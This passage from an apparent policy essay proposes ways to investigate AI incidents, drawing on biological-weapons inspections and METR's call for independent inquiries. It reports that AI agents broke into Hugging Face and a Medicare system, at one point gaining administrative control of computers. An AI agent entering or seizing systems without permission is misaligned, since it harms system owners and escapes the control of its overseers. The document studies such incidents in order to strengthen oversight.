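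The origin of an AI incident, like that of an outbreak, is not always obvious. For several days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, the public did not know whether criminals, a foreign government or an AI agent was responsible. In November, Britain's Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but investigations were continuing. A rule that covered only incidents already known to involve AI would exclude such cases when an inquiry would be most useful.

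Access could expose trade and security secrets. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning and withheld details of how it had trained and used the main model. Records of a break-in may also describe security weaknesses that other attackers could use. Chemical inspections protect unrelated secrets, but this would be harder at an AI company, because the model under investigation may itself be the most valuable secret. The US government would be especially unlikely to admit a team with Chinese members, and the Chinese government would presumably be just as reluctant to admit Americans.

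Finally, states have not agreed on what counts as a breach for AI incidents. The BWC prohibits biological weapons, so a complaint under it has a legal standard even when the facts are disputed. For AI incidents, California's definition mostly requires an injury or a catastrophic risk, and the US–China channel has no published threshold. A rule for starting an inquiry needs a description of the event that officials in different countries would apply in the same way. It does not need a full code of conduct, because WHO can ask about an outbreak without alleging that anybody broke the law.

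### Proposals for independent investigations

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need much deeper access than a company normally gives. It also thinks narrower first inquiries could be useful, because they would give the public the basic facts sooner. The table compares METR's main requirements with what OpenAI provided after the Hugging Face break-in.

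| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| To run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

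These requirements concern the depth of an inquiry, but somebody must still have the power to start one. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the online forum LessWrong, suggested considering a law that would make companies submit to an inquiry when an incident passed a "predetermined severity", unless they voluntarily offered the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

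The suggestion is brief and does not define that level, but it would take the launch decision out of the company's hands. The main argument against it is METR's worry about discouraging cooperation. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back to fill gaps, and a company might be less helpful if it expected a penalty. But in a voluntary inquiry, the company can leave out the questions most likely to embarrass it. It can also decline to invite anybody, which is more likely in a serious case. Forlini notes that even after three reports on the incident, OpenAI had not published the specific prompt it gave the agents.

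An older proposal would start inspections before any incident. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI projects. An international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a threshold of capability or resources, and require audits. Like Tóth's random visits under the draft BWC protocol, these inspections would imply no suspicion. They might not have prevented or uncovered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found only by searching an enormous number of past runs. But an agency with inspectors already in place could have started an inquiry quickly.

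### What the biological rules suggest

METR's proposal mainly covers access, and Britain's mainly covers reporting. Past biological investigations suggest a further set of rules for the period between the report and the inquiry. Neither METR nor the British government has proposed the design below, and it is untested.

The triggering event could be an AI agent entering, altering or disabling a computer system in another state without permission. This covers the Medicare breach and does not require an injury, intent to attack or agreement on who was at fault. It would leave out other kinds of harm, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot, which would need their own definition. States would also have to exclude trivial cases, since agents visit a vast number of websites and some will ignore minor restrictions. Under a loose definition, most inquiries could be unnecessary, as they were under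 the loose trigger in the example of 200 unusual outbreaks.

The developer would have to notify both its own government and the affected state within a fixed time of discovering the incident. Each government would need a contact point staffed at all hours. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox only once a day. The US–China channel could serve this purpose for those two countries if it had staff and a threshold, but Australia and most other states would still need one of their own.

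A notice would automatically require the developer and the victim to preserve their records, with a sealed copy going to an outside custodian. No government would have to accuse anybody first. If the victim did not know who was responsible, as in the Hugging Face case, its report could instead require all large developers to search their own logs and answer within a few days. Such a request for verification, addressed to companies, might have led OpenAI to its own agents slightly sooner. If OpenAI had searched quickly enough, the request would also have secured the message board before the agents had administrative control of the computers holding it.

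The next step could be a short inquiry based on the preserved records, followed by a full investigation unless a large majority of states voted to stop it. To protect secrets, the host state's AI safety institute could do the work on the company's premises, with a representative of the affected state present, much as other states take part in air accident investigations. That arrangement would suit Australia and the United States. It would be much less convincing if the host government itself had used the agent, because the government would be investigating its own conduct.

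The design could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through its own review, and a company that expected an inquiry after every discovery could avoid one by not searching its records. African governments seem to have responded to similar incentives when reporting meningitis. The rules could require AI developers to search past runs regularly, and could set lower penalties for incidents that a company found and reported itself.
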